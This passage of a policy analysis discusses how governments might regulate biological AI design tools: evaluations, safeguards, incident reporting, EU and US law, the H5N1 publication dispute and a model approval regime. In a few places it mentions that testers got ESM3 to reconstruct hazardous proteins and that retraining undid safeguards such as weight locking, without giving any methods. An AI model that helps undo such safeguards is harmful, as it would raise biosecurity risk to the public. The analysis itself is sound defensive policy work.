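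A model would be covered if its developer used a very large amount of compute to train it on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data. Bloomfield and colleagues give 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example. A model trained with less compute would also be covered if its training data was especially sensitive and not widely accessible, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. Regulators could adjust the definition, within limits, as the technology changed. They might later need to add models that can run laboratory experiments on their own, even if those models were not trained directly on biological data.

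The evaluators would test whether a model could plausibly help someone make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or evade immunity and medical treatment. They would use harmless stand-ins where a real test would be dangerous, and decide in advance what result would count as a meaningful increase in capability. For an AI-controlled laboratory robot, for example, they might measure the percentage of steps in making a benign virus that the robot can complete without human help. Officials would favour openness by default, but if the results were bad enough, they could limit access to the model or require the developer to offer it only through an API.

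At the example threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the first case would cover no known specialised biological tool. That figure is the order's general threshold, not its biological one, and is about 45 times the estimate for Evo 2 above. Almost all the models covered would therefore fall under the second case, which would miss EVEscape because that model was trained on public sequences. This makes the proposal a precaution against future models trained on data that hardly anyone has yet, not a response to the tools that the Index rated Red a year later. Bloomfield and colleagues more or less accept this, since they expected the models of 2024 to pass. A government worried about current tools would need a wider definition than theirs.

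The proposal also goes beyond a duty to evaluate, because an agency that can restrict a model after a bad result has some of the power of a licensing authority. A milder version would require the developer to obtain an independent evaluation, file the results and wait a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, before release. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but knowing that officials had read the results and could warn DNA screeners or ask for changes.

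### Compulsory safeguards and incident reports

The Belfer Center's August 2026 report focuses more on what happens after a tool is available. It recommends that Congress mandate binding national standards for classifying the risks of biological AI tools and controlling access to them, with levels similar to those used for laboratory safety. The federal government would help by running a secure platform where developers could host their models, check users and watch for misuse. Combining the two makes sense because many academic groups could not control access without such a platform, and many would not bother to use one unless the law required them to control access.

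The Belfer Center recommends that developers of "frontier biological design tools" document a dual-use risk assessment before they release the weights or allow unrestricted further training. It also calls for standards on the release of weights, training code and the means to fine-tune a model. A legislature would have to define "frontier", which the recommendation does not do, and decide how binding the standards would be, since the recommendation refers first to "federal guidance" and then to "mandatory risk-based standards".

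Drafters would do better to specify the result a safeguard must achieve than to name the safeguard. ESM3's developers would have complied with a law requiring them to remove hazardous sequences from their training data, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that testers later got the model to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large share of attempts. A fixed list of safeguards would also have left out weight locking, a newer technique that makes an open model harder to retrain for a restricted purpose. Even with weight locking, informed attackers recovered some of the abilities it was meant to suppress. A law could instead require developers to show that an independent tester could not restore a named capability within a stated budget of time and money. This duty would apply to both old and new techniques.

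For tools under managed access, the Belfer Center recommends keeping logs that would reveal unusual or high-risk use. A developer who noticed suspicious use would have a person review it, ask for more proof of identity, suspend the account or refer the matter to the authorities. Its report also calls for compulsory incident reporting for high-risk AI systems in general.

An incident-reporting law for biological tools would have to define an incident, which is harder than it is for an aircraft or a factory. Useful categories might include theft of unreleased weights, discovery of a way to bypass a safeguard, and a credible sign that a user intends harm. Failed attempts are worth including because real attacks are so rare that regulators would learn almost nothing from them alone. Reports would need to be confidential, since describing how someone bypassed a safeguard could help others do the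 same. The law should also protect developers who report promptly, since they would otherwise have a reason to avoid looking for incidents.

The Belfer Center report also considers legal liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer would pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would pay even if it had taken care, as keepers of wild animals do in some legal traditions. The report treats liability as a backstop to safety requirements, which seems right for biological tools, because after an epidemic it would be very difficult to prove which tool the attacker had used, and no university could pay for the damage. The risk of a lawsuit might still persuade a company's insurers to ask about its safeguards. The report also suggests legal protection for organisations that use independent audits and thorough testing, as well as tax credits, preference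 in government contracts and priority access to federal testing facilities. Tax credits would do little for a university, but access to testing facilities might help.

### Whether European law covers the tools

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties similar to several of these, but mostly on models other than biological design tools. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. These duties can apply to a biological tool only if it counts as general-purpose, and most such tools do not.

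The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that is general and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rough test. A model passes if its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 meets the compute threshold but fails the test because it generates proteins. The Belfer Center mentions two protein generators, MP4 and Pinal, that take instructions in plain English, but they would probably fail too because the test depends on what a model generates.

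The Commission's test is indicative, and its guidelines allow that, in exceptional cases, a model that fails the test could still count as general-purpose because it is general in other ways. The developer of a broad biological model might then face the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models. Stricter duties would apply only if the model also posed a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Evo 2 used a fifth to a quarter of that amount, on the estimate above. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk, and the Act's criteria for doing so mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. This might be a way to regulate models like ESM3, but it is not a reliable one until the Commission has said how it interprets the definition of a general-purpose model.

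Whether a system counts as "high-risk", the Act's other main category, depends largely on its intended use. Halstead explains that the list of high-risk uses does not include help with biological weapons, and that developers do not intend their tools for that use. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, which could remove many university tools whatever their capabilities.

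Halstead's view that only new legislation could bring biological tools within the Act still seems correct for narrow tools such as EVEscape. For the broadest models, the Commission may be able to respond without new legislation by revising its guidelines. Halstead also expected the Act to cover future models that combine a chatbot with advanced biological abilities. Open release would not necessarily exempt such models, because the Act's partial exemption for open models does not extend to those with systemic risk.

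### Whether American state laws do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models designed for general use and trained on broad data with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. The Act does not cover specialised biological tools, because they are not designed for general use and are trained with less compute, and a university laboratory would not meet the revenue threshold. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it leaves out the same tools. An Illinois frontier law will also leave them out unless its threshold is far lower than California's and its definition includes specialised models.

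These laws could still affect biological tools indirectly. A large AI company that has to assess whether its chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon should consider what the chatbot can do when it operates a design tool. This check would be worthwhile, but the tool's developer would have no duty to take part, and people could use the tool with an open-weight agent from a company the law does not cover.

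A state could adapt the California model for biological tools, but lowering the compute threshold alone would reproduce the problems of the 2023 order. Keeping the revenue test would exclude most of the academic groups that build the tools. To include these groups, a legislature would need a definition based on data or capability, and would probably have to help fund their compliance.

### What compliance would cost a university group

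Compliance costs are a serious objection because, as Halstead observes, developers are numerous and scattered. Commerce estimated that its 2024 proposal would take respondents 5,000 hours a year in total and affect at most 15 companies. If 15 were affected, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or eight weeks of one person's full-time work. Commerce had well-resourced technology firms in mind. For a university group that trained a model for $10,000, eight weeks of a researcher's time could cost as much as the training.

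The proposal defined "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions. A rule needs that breadth to reach the people who build biological tools, but the reporting system for large technology companies would need changes before it was applied to them. After a single notice, a developer with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. A biological rule could instead require one short notice before training on sensitive data and another before release.

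Bloomfield and colleagues answer the objection mainly by keeping the scope narrow and asking for enough public money to make reviews fast. This is persuasive for evaluations, which only a few tools would need. It is less so for the paperwork, because even groups the rule doesn't cover have to read it to find that out. A free helpline and a binding reply within two weeks would probably save academics more time than an exemption written in legal language. Exempting universities altogether would be simpler still, but it would excuse the developers of many leading tools and encourage companies to publish through academic partners.

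### Whether developers would move abroad

Bloomfield and colleagues give some reason to think that one country's rules would still cover many models if some developers moved abroad. They examined 59 publications describing biological models and found that 58% had an author in the United States, compared with 19% for Britain and 14% each for China and Germany. Of the 20 models trained with the most compute, 18 had an American author, and one of the two exceptions was a modified version of a Meta model.

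Those figures probably overstate American control. An American co-author does not mean that the work took place in the United States, and we can learn little about small, specialised models from a count of the largest ones. The leading tools in the Index came from 24 countries. Even so, most academics seem unlikely to relocate, because they have jobs, students and grants where they are. An international team would more plausibly ask its member in the country with the weakest rules to post the weights.

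A law can deal with part of that by applying to people and organisations as well as places. The Commerce proposal covered American citizens, permanent residents and the foreign branches of American organisations, along with anyone located in the United States. An American scientist could not have escaped it by uploading a model from Toronto. It would not have reached a foreign team with no American members, which would require agreement between governments. Bloomfield and colleagues want countries to harmonise their standards, but they do not want the most advanced countries to delay effective evaluations until everyone agrees. That is the right priority as long as the duties place little burden on developers, but having similar rules in other countries matters more as the burden grows.

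### Enforcement once the weights are public

Most of these duties depend on the developer controlling the model, and an open release ends that control. A fine would punish the release without reversing it. Duties on open tools therefore have to take effect before publication to matter. Evaluators also need to test what the model can do after someone retrains it, since scientists retrained Evo 1 within weeks of its release.

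Legal duties are also hard to enforce against people who adapt open models. The law could treat a substantial adaptation as a new model and place duties on whoever made it. Established laboratories and companies would mostly comply, but anonymous users would not, and inspectors could not find every copy. Websites that distribute models are easier to find, so a government could require them to ask for proof of evaluation before hosting a covered biological tool. This would make careless release less common, although a determined person could still share the files in other ways.

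Regulators also need a way to check what developers tell them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a cryptographic method, the zero-knowledge proof, that could let a developer show that a particular private model got a stated result on a particular test, without revealing the model's weights. This would help with companies that refuse to hand over a valuable model. But it cannot prove that a model has no dangerous abilities beyond those tested, and it still takes substantial computing power for large biological models. For now, spot checks by evaluators with direct access to the model would be simpler.

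A legislature could require the developers of the eight open-source Red tools to evaluate their next versions, but requiring them to evaluate the current versions would take up the developers' time and protect almost nobody.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

Governments can require evaluations by law much sooner than universities can train people to do them. Britain is still recruiting evaluators, and budget cuts threaten the American bodies that would do the work. If the law took effect before the evaluators were ready, developers would either wait months for a test or get a superficial one. The delay would hurt researchers, and a superficial test could be worse than none, because a developer could cite it as proof that a risky model was safe.

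Bloomfield and colleagues suggest standard, automated tests where possible, which would let a small staff handle more models. That should work for common types of tool, such as protein language models, once specialists agree on what to measure. It will work less well for an unusual tool that needs its own test. Private laboratories could do some of the testing if the government accredited them and repeated a sample of their results, though they and the government may need the same few experts.

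A government could phase in the duties. Handling reports and incident notices takes a secure office and a few people who understand the subject, so those duties could begin within months of passing a law. The government could then use the reports to estimate how many tools are likely to need an evaluation each year, and hire for that number before making evaluation compulsory. The law could delay this requirement until evaluators are ready, for example when they have completed ten trial assessments and can return a result within 60 days.

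## Requiring government approval or a licence before publication

Under an approval regime, a developer would need the government's permission before publishing a tool. Under the duties described so far, a developer could comply fully and still publish a tool that did badly in its evaluation. Approval is the strictest control considered here, and Halstead treats it only as a possible later step. No government appears to require it for biological design tools today.

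The closest precedent is a dispute over two influenza papers in 2011 and 2012. Governments had no settled procedure for withholding dangerous research results, so they improvised one after the papers had gone to the journals. A system designed in advance could work better, but its burden would be hard to justify for more than a few tools a year.

### How an approval regime would work

The law would have to specify which releases need permission. Officials could require a full application only when a developer's notice or test results suggest a serious capability. Other developers could publish after a brief wait.

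A licensing law needs to define "release" broadly. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill that never became law, defined it to include selling a model, publishing it as open source and giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to it. For biological tools, the definition should also cover publishing the training code and data if others could cheaply rebuild the model from them.

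The developer would submit a confidential application describing the model, its training data, test results and safeguards, and how the developer plans to release it. The application should also explain who would use the tool and what they would lose without it, because reviewers who read only about dangers will tend to refuse.

The reviewing body would need experts in the biology, the model and DNA screening, and someone who develops vaccines or treatments. A panel made up only of security officials would probably undervalue medical benefits. During the influenza dispute, the Congressional Research Service warned in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* that maximising security could harm public health and science, while maximising scientific progress could create security risks.

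A 60-day deadline would leave time for testing, but the law also has to specify what happens if the reviewers miss it. Automatic approval would let dangerous tools through when the office is understaffed, while automatic refusal would allow the same office to block research indefinitely by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would let reviewers extend the deadline once, by 30 days, if they give written reasons. After that, the government would have to ask a court for more time.

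Reviewers should have four possible decisions:

- **Release.** The developer may publish the weights. This should be the usual result, particularly if an equivalent tool is already public.
- **Release with managed access.** Verified users may use a hosted version, and a few may receive the weights.
- **Delay.** The developer waits until a stated date so that somebody can complete a specific task, such as updating DNA screening software.
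- **Refuse.** The developer may not share the tool. The refusal should expire after a year unless reviewers renew it, because public tools may have caught up by then.

A refusal should depend on a named capability and a stated scale of harm, not a general worry about dual use. Drafters could start from the definition of catastrophic risk in *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill text dated 22 July. It covers a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include help with a biological weapon.

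Developers should be able to appeal a decision to specialists who took no part in it, and then to a court that can examine confidential evidence. The heaviest penalties should be for people who knowingly publish a model that was refused approval. A doctoral student who misreads the definition of a covered tool and uploads one by mistake should get a warning and a quick way to take the files down.

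### Approving a release, licensing a developer and licensing an export

Governments can require approval for a particular release, for an organisation or for moving technology across a border. The choice affects what action they can still take after granting approval.

| Permission | What the government decides | What it can achieve by withdrawing permission | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of one release | Whether and how a developer may share a particular model | It can end hosted access, but cannot recall published weights | The 2024 Senate bill |
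| Licence for a developer or holder | Whether an organisation may build or keep covered tools, and on what conditions | It can stop further work and order the organisation to delete its copies | US select agent rules, for pathogens |
| Export licence | Whether certain technology may leave the country | It can stop further transfers, but not the use of copies already abroad | The Dutch licence for an H5N1 paper |

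The United States already licenses possession of dangerous organisms, although it calls the process registration. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture before it holds any listed pathogen or toxin, unless an exemption applies. The FBI checks the people who will have access, inspectors visit the site, and the agencies must approve transfers in advance. A registration lasts at most three years. The laboratory must also report any theft, loss or release.

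A legislature could write similar rules for the weights of a very capable biological model. The holder would register the servers that store the weights, limit who could copy the weights and report any theft. This might work for a model that five institutions hold, but it would be pointless for one as widely downloaded as Evo 2. Files are also harder to track than organisms. Someone who steals a pathogen has to keep it alive and contained, whereas a copied model works as well as the original and leaves the original in place.

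Laboratory equipment is easier to license than design tools. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends a federal licence for sensitive machines, with checks on buyers, approval before purchase, registration of owners and tracking of later transfers. Such a licence would not restrict the design tools themselves, but it would make their designs harder to use.

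Export licensing is poorly suited to controlling openly released models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule exempted published weights, so a developer could have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign partner but not to publish it for anyone to download. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

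### The H5N1 influenza papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, nearly all of whom had caught it from birds. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted a paper on similar work to *Nature*.

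NIH had helped to fund Fouchier's research. *Science* referred his manuscript to NIH, which passed it in October to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), according to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017). In December the board unanimously advised against publishing it unless the authors removed some details of their methods. It also wanted details removed from Kawaoka's paper. The US health department agreed, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the resulting request to the journals unprecedented.

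The board had only made a request. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) points out that American law did not restrict scientists from posting such results online themselves. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that the board's request still allowed for people with a legitimate need to know, who were supposed to receive the details. But nobody had the authority to choose those people, according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, partly because one laboratory was Dutch and one of the journals was international.

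In February 2012, participants in a World Health Organization meeting recommended full publication because the results could help health agencies monitor H5N1. The NSABB then considered revised manuscripts and reversed its advice in March. A third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper.

The Dutch government had meanwhile begun to look for a way to control the paper. On 8 March, parliamentary committees questioned the health minister, the security and justice minister, and the state secretary for economic affairs, agriculture and innovation about the research (Dutch Parliament, 2012). None of their departments had a law written for controlling such a paper. Officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available, according to van der Bruggen's presentation *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015).

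European Union rules controlled exports of "dual-use" technology, which has both civil and military uses, and the control list included highly pathogenic H5 influenza viruses. The Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript to a journal in the United States would be an export. Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* that Fouchier at first said he was prepared to defy the rules. The maximum penalty was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

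Fouchier eventually applied for a licence under protest on 24 April 2012 and received it three days later, according to Charatsis in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. *Science* published his paper in June, about a month after Kawaoka's had appeared online.

### What the Dutch courts decided

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement even though the paper was already public. The European rules exempted "basic scientific research" and information "in the public domain", and Fouchier argued that his work was both. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem disagreed, reading the exemptions narrowly because the rules were meant to prevent the spread of weapons.

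As Enemark recounts, the court found that the study went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish it as further evidence that it was new. The court also found that the work was not basic research, because it considered an airborne H5N1 virus a practical goal. It added that scientists could not decide for themselves whether the exemption applied. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would therefore need a permit in future.

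The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015 (accounts differ on the date). The court found that Fouchier had suffered no damage that a ruling could remedy, because he had received his licence, and that the lower court should not have heard the case. It did not decide whether the export rules applied to scientific papers.

Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that the common opinion was that scientists still needed a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying for one. To test the rule, a scientist therefore had to either hold back a paper during a lawsuit that might take years or publish it without a licence and risk prosecution.

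### What carries over to model weights

The H5N1 dispute is probably most useful as a warning about timing. Van der Bruggen said that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking a rule. His laboratory had upgraded its safety measures, and funders had considered the project years earlier. The dispute began when the paper was ready and the results were more striking than the team had expected. A university could likewise comply with every condition on its grant and finish a worrying model a month before a conference deadline. A good approval regime would therefore offer developers a preliminary opinion before training, when they can still easily change their plans.

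The dispute also shows why reviewers need options other than allowing or refusing publication. Enemark criticises the European rules for offering only those two. He proposes a "targeted export" permit that would let scientists send their full results to named recipients. The government would pay for the transfer and share the findings with the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention, so that they did not suspect a secret weapons programme.

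That compromise would work better for models than for papers, because scientists can use a hosted model without receiving its weights but have to read a secret method to use it. Reviewers could let hundreds of people use a model while giving copies to very few.

Other parts of the precedent are less helpful. The NSABB could read a paper to see what it disclosed, but reviewers can't assess a model by reading its billions of weights, and users may ask it questions that its developers never considered. Reviewers have to test the model, including after further training. Removing details also protects a paper better than a model. Somebody would have to repeat the missing experiments to complete a redacted paper, whereas cheap retraining restored most of what Maiwald and colleagues' protein models had lost.

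Fouchier and two colleagues argued that publishing their methods added little risk because others had already described how to make similar viruses. Enemark replied that collecting scattered information and explaining it clearly can make misuse easier. This applies even more strongly to a model, which can combine patterns from millions of public sequences. Reviewers should therefore compare a new model with other available models, not just ask whether its training data was public.

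Finally, governments should not rely on export law to control publication. Van der Bruggen thought that publishing in a Dutch journal would not formally require an export licence, even though readers abroad could see the paper within minutes. A developer could make the same argument about uploading model weights to a Dutch server. The research exemption is a further problem because, according to Export Law Blog, American universities often cite publication as evidence that work is exempt "fundamental research". This raises the question of whether scientists can exempt sensitive work just by publishing it.

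The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a small permanent board to advise scientists on such cases. In October 2014 the government decided that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent. An approval regime for models should include such a board, since developers are more likely to accept a refusal from respected scientists than from an export office.

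### The Senate bill of 2024

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act came much closer to a purpose-built regime. Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with Republican, Democratic and independent co-sponsors. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with $50 million in authorised funding and staff who understood AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

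The office would have designed an evaluation for biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. Each developer of a covered model would have run the evaluation and sent the results to the office before deployment. The office would have compared the results with a baseline of what a person could do without access to such a model. That comparison is sensible for the first dangerous tool, but if nine similar models are already public, a tenth could look dangerous by that standard while adding almost nothing to what people can already do.

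After receiving a notice, the office could have started a review and would have had 90 days to finish it. It could have prohibited deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks. The developer would then have received an explanation and technical feedback, and could have asked for another 90-day review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. Other violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

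The bill covered models designed to produce outputs relating to biology only if their developers had trained them with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No known specialised biological tool was trained with that many, so the bill would have covered none of them. The Commerce Secretary would have had to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, but only Congress could have made those changes.

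Two other features of the bill would have caused problems for open biological tools. The office could prohibit a deployment or leave it alone, but it had no explicit power to approve managed access. The bill also did not expressly stop a developer from releasing a model during a review, and it left the timing of the developer's duties to later regulations. A prohibition issued after release would still have some effect on a chatbot on a company's server, but it would come too late for open weights, which could already have been downloaded.

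The Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* says the bill would ensure a presumption of approval, to avoid unnecessary obstacles to deployment. Even a stricter law should start from this presumption, because most applicants will be trying to help medicine.

Congress never debated these details. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a bill-tracking page, lists no action after the bill's introduction, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the bill as defunct. The sponsors introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, so its failure is little evidence of how much support a similar bill might get.

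### Licensed private auditors as an alternative

The Belfer Center considers direct government licensing of the most advanced general-purpose models but does not recommend it. Developers would need approval before training, deploying or materially changing a model above a set level of capability or risk, and the government could suspend or revoke a licence. The center expects Congress to move too slowly and the licensing agency to struggle to hire experts, who can earn more in industry. Without its own experts, the agency could come to depend on the companies it regulates.

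It prefers a system proposed by the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set safety goals and license private firms to enforce them. Developers would have to pay for audits and red-teaming by these firms, which could impose requirements and fines. With demand guaranteed, the firms should attract investment and talent that a government office could not.

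Auditors who depend on the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. The Belfer Center compares this danger to the role of credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that developers fund the auditing system without choosing or directly paying their auditors, and that auditors face limits on later working for firms they have audited.

Those rules are sensible, but the market may be too small to support auditors for biological design tools. If only five or ten tools a year needed a full review, there would be too little work for several competing firms, especially if each tool required different specialists. University groups could not pay commercial fees. A public body that hires outside experts for each case would be more practical. Licensed auditors could still test whether general-purpose models can operate dangerous biological tools, since the large AI companies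 can pay for those tests.

The same report considers compulsory liability insurance, with lower premiums for developers who use better safeguards. Insurers would struggle to set premiums for biological tools because they have almost no past attacks to learn from.

### Why a government might require permission

The main argument for requiring approval is that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A reporting duty or a fine leaves the developer free to publish, whereas an approval regime lets the government block publication before it happens.

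Enemark resists a similar argument about the H5N1 papers. He says the harm from a pandemic is not irreversible in the way that some environmental damage is, because pandemics end and governments can reduce their effects. But the deaths a pandemic causes are irreversible. His point is more persuasive as a warning that irreversibility alone does not justify refusing permission to publish, since every scientific publication is irreversible and most are harmless.

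How much delay is acceptable depends on how well the trigger for review selects dangerous tools. Suppose that a review holds up each covered tool for 60 days and that one covered tool in 50 is seriously dangerous. If reviewers always recognised the dangerous one, they would delay 50 tools for each one they caught, which adds up to about eight years of lost use of a typical tool. If they recognised only half of the dangerous tools, the loss would be about 16 years for each one caught. With a broader trigger, under which only one covered tool in 1,000 was dangerous, the loss would be about 164 years even if reviewers were perfect. Losing eight years of use might be justified to prevent a serious contribution to an epidemic, but losing 164 years would be very hard to defend.

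Developers also do not bear all the harm from misuse. A laboratory that publishes a powerful model gains citations, grants and sometimes customers, while an attack would harm strangers. Lawsuits are unlikely to correct this.

Fouchier had served on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, and van der Bruggen says Fouchier consulted the code and believed his project complied with it. Other experts who looked at the work wanted to withhold the details. They were not necessarily right, but the case shows why even a well-intentioned researcher shouldn't be the only judge of whether to publish their own work.

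However, developers do not receive all the benefits of their tools either. If a published model helps another laboratory make a vaccine, patients gain much more than the developer does. An approval office would have an incentive to be too cautious, since the public would blame it for an attack but would rarely hear about a treatment that arrived late. Officials could counter this by publishing how many applications they delay and asking medical researchers each year how the delays affected their work.

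### Whether free-speech law allows it

In the United States, an order that prevents publication is called a prior restraint, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. National security can occasionally justify a restraint. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

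Courts have extended some of this protection to software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

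American courts do not appear to have settled how these cases apply to weights. Nobody can read a list of billions of parameters as a programmer reads source code, so a court could treat the weights as a working product. But scientists share weights so that others can check and extend their research, which resembles the exchange of ideas that the courts protected.

A licensing law would have a better chance of surviving in court if it exempted scientific papers and covered only model weights, and perhaps the code and data needed to rebuild them, for a narrow list of capabilities. It should also follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system. Under that decision, the licensing body must act quickly, the government must justify the restraint, and a court must be able to review it promptly. A law that let officials postpone decisions indefinitely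 would be at serious risk of being struck down. Even a careful law might not survive, so Congress should not rely on approval alone to protect against dangerous tools.

### Delay, bad predictions and other practical objections

Researchers worry that requiring approval would slow medical research. When the Dutch court upheld the licence requirement, the European Society for Virology warned the European Commission that officials might have to screen hundreds of manuscripts, which could delay information needed to prepare for disease. The Dutch decision on the licence took three days, but that is little reassurance because the NSABB and the World Health Organization had already spent months on the paper.

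A narrow trigger would prevent most such delays. Developers of covered tools could also offer vaccine researchers supervised access during the 60-day review, so that urgent work could continue. In an outbreak, reviewers could take relevant tools first and decide within days. These measures would not help a small group whose main collaborators need to modify the weights themselves, and that group could fairly object to the delay.

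Another objection is that reviewers cannot predict misuse. The NSABB unanimously requested cuts to the manuscripts, but about three months later a majority of its members supported publication. The manuscripts had changed by then, and members had also changed their judgement of the benefits and risks. Enemark argues that a confident decision was impossible because there was too little evidence to estimate the probability of benefit or harm, and no common scale for comparing public health with security.

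Reviewers of models would face the same uncertainty about how many people might attempt an attack. They could still test whether a model performs a specified task much better than public tools do. The results wouldn't show whether anyone will misuse the model, but they would identify many models for which refusing approval would achieve nothing. If the tests are inconclusive, reviewers should follow the presumption of approval unless the possible harm is extreme.

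A refusal also has little effect if somebody abroad publishes an equivalent tool. The Dutch licence applied to Fouchier's paper but not to Kawaoka's, which reached the public first. Reviewers can allow for this by asking how far ahead of other groups the applicant is. A lead of two years may justify a refusal, while a lead of two months may justify only a short delay. If an equivalent tool is already public, reviewers should approve the release. International agreement would make longer restrictions more useful.

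Finally, an approval office could become a target, because it would collect descriptions of the most worrying tools, and perhaps the tools themselves. Governments also make mistakes with dangerous material. Van der Bruggen lists three incidents at American federal laboratories that came to light in the summer of 2014, including an accidental shipment of live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox samples.

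The office can reduce this risk by collecting less. If the developer's server is secure, the weights could stay there and testers could connect to it for a few weeks. If it isn't, the weights could move temporarily to an isolated government machine. Reviewers should not ask for examples of dangerous designs. They should store the test results separately from the application and delete whatever they don't need for an appeal. Some concentration of risk would remain, which is another reason to keep the number of applications small.

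### One application from submission to decision

Suppose a research institute has trained a model to redesign the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, so that patients' immune systems are less likely to reject the treatment. The institute wants to publish the model's weights with a paper.

The institute sent a short notice before training because it planned to use unpublished measurements of viral immunity. Officials replied that the institute would need approval to release the model. When the model is ready, the institute applies for open release and names the hospitals and companies that want to use the model. The office confirms within five days that the application is complete, and the 60-day period begins.

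Two testers connect to the model on the institute's server and compare it with the best public tool, using only harmless viruses. The model is much better at the gene-therapy task. On an unrelated virus, it does no better than the public tool at first, but clearly outperforms it after a week of further training on public data. The testers conclude that somebody could probably adapt the model to viruses that cause disease. They can't tell how well the resulting designs would work outside a computer.

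The panel meets on day 40. Its gene-therapy specialist explains that most users only need to submit a sequence and receive suggestions, while about a dozen laboratories need to train the model further on their own data. The panel sends the institute a draft decision and gives it a week to correct any errors.

On day 58 the office approves release with managed access. The institute may publish its paper and offer a hosted version to verified users. The dozen laboratories may receive the weights if they store them securely and don't pass them on. The office refuses open release for one year, explaining that a modest amount of retraining gave the model a capability that no public tool had.

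The institute appeals, arguing that a foreign group will soon publish an equally good model. The appeal panel upholds the decision because no equivalent tool is available yet, but it orders the office to reconsider within 14 days if one appears. Nine months later, the foreign group posts its model. Testers find that it performs equally well, so the office lifts the restriction.

The refusal has delayed open access by nine months. DNA screening companies could have used that time to test their software against the institute's model, but only if the office had arranged access for them when it refused.

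## Choosing a step and deciding when to move to another

Few tools justify requiring approval before publication, and most justify no restriction. A government therefore has to choose a response for each tool or small group of similar tools, instead of one for the whole field. It can do this by asking six questions in order. The answers will change as developers release new tools, so officials should decide in advance which findings would lead them to tighten or loosen a rule.

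### Six questions to ask about a tool

1. **How severe is the capability?** Officials should state what the tool could help someone do and how bad the result could be. If specialists can't describe a plausible route to serious harm, the government needs no restriction.
2. **How much does the tool add to what is already possible?** The comparison is with the best public tool and with what a competent biologist can do without either.
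3. **Are the weights already open?** If they are, controls on access to this version come too late. The government can still act on the next version, on DNA orders and on defences.
4. **Does a working safeguard exist?** A safeguard works if independent testers have failed to undo it within a stated budget, in the form in which the developer will release the tool.
5. **How many useful projects would the measure burden?** Officials should find out who uses the tool and what those people would do without it.
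6. **Can the government reverse the measure?** A restriction that expires after a year needs less evidence than a statute with no end date.

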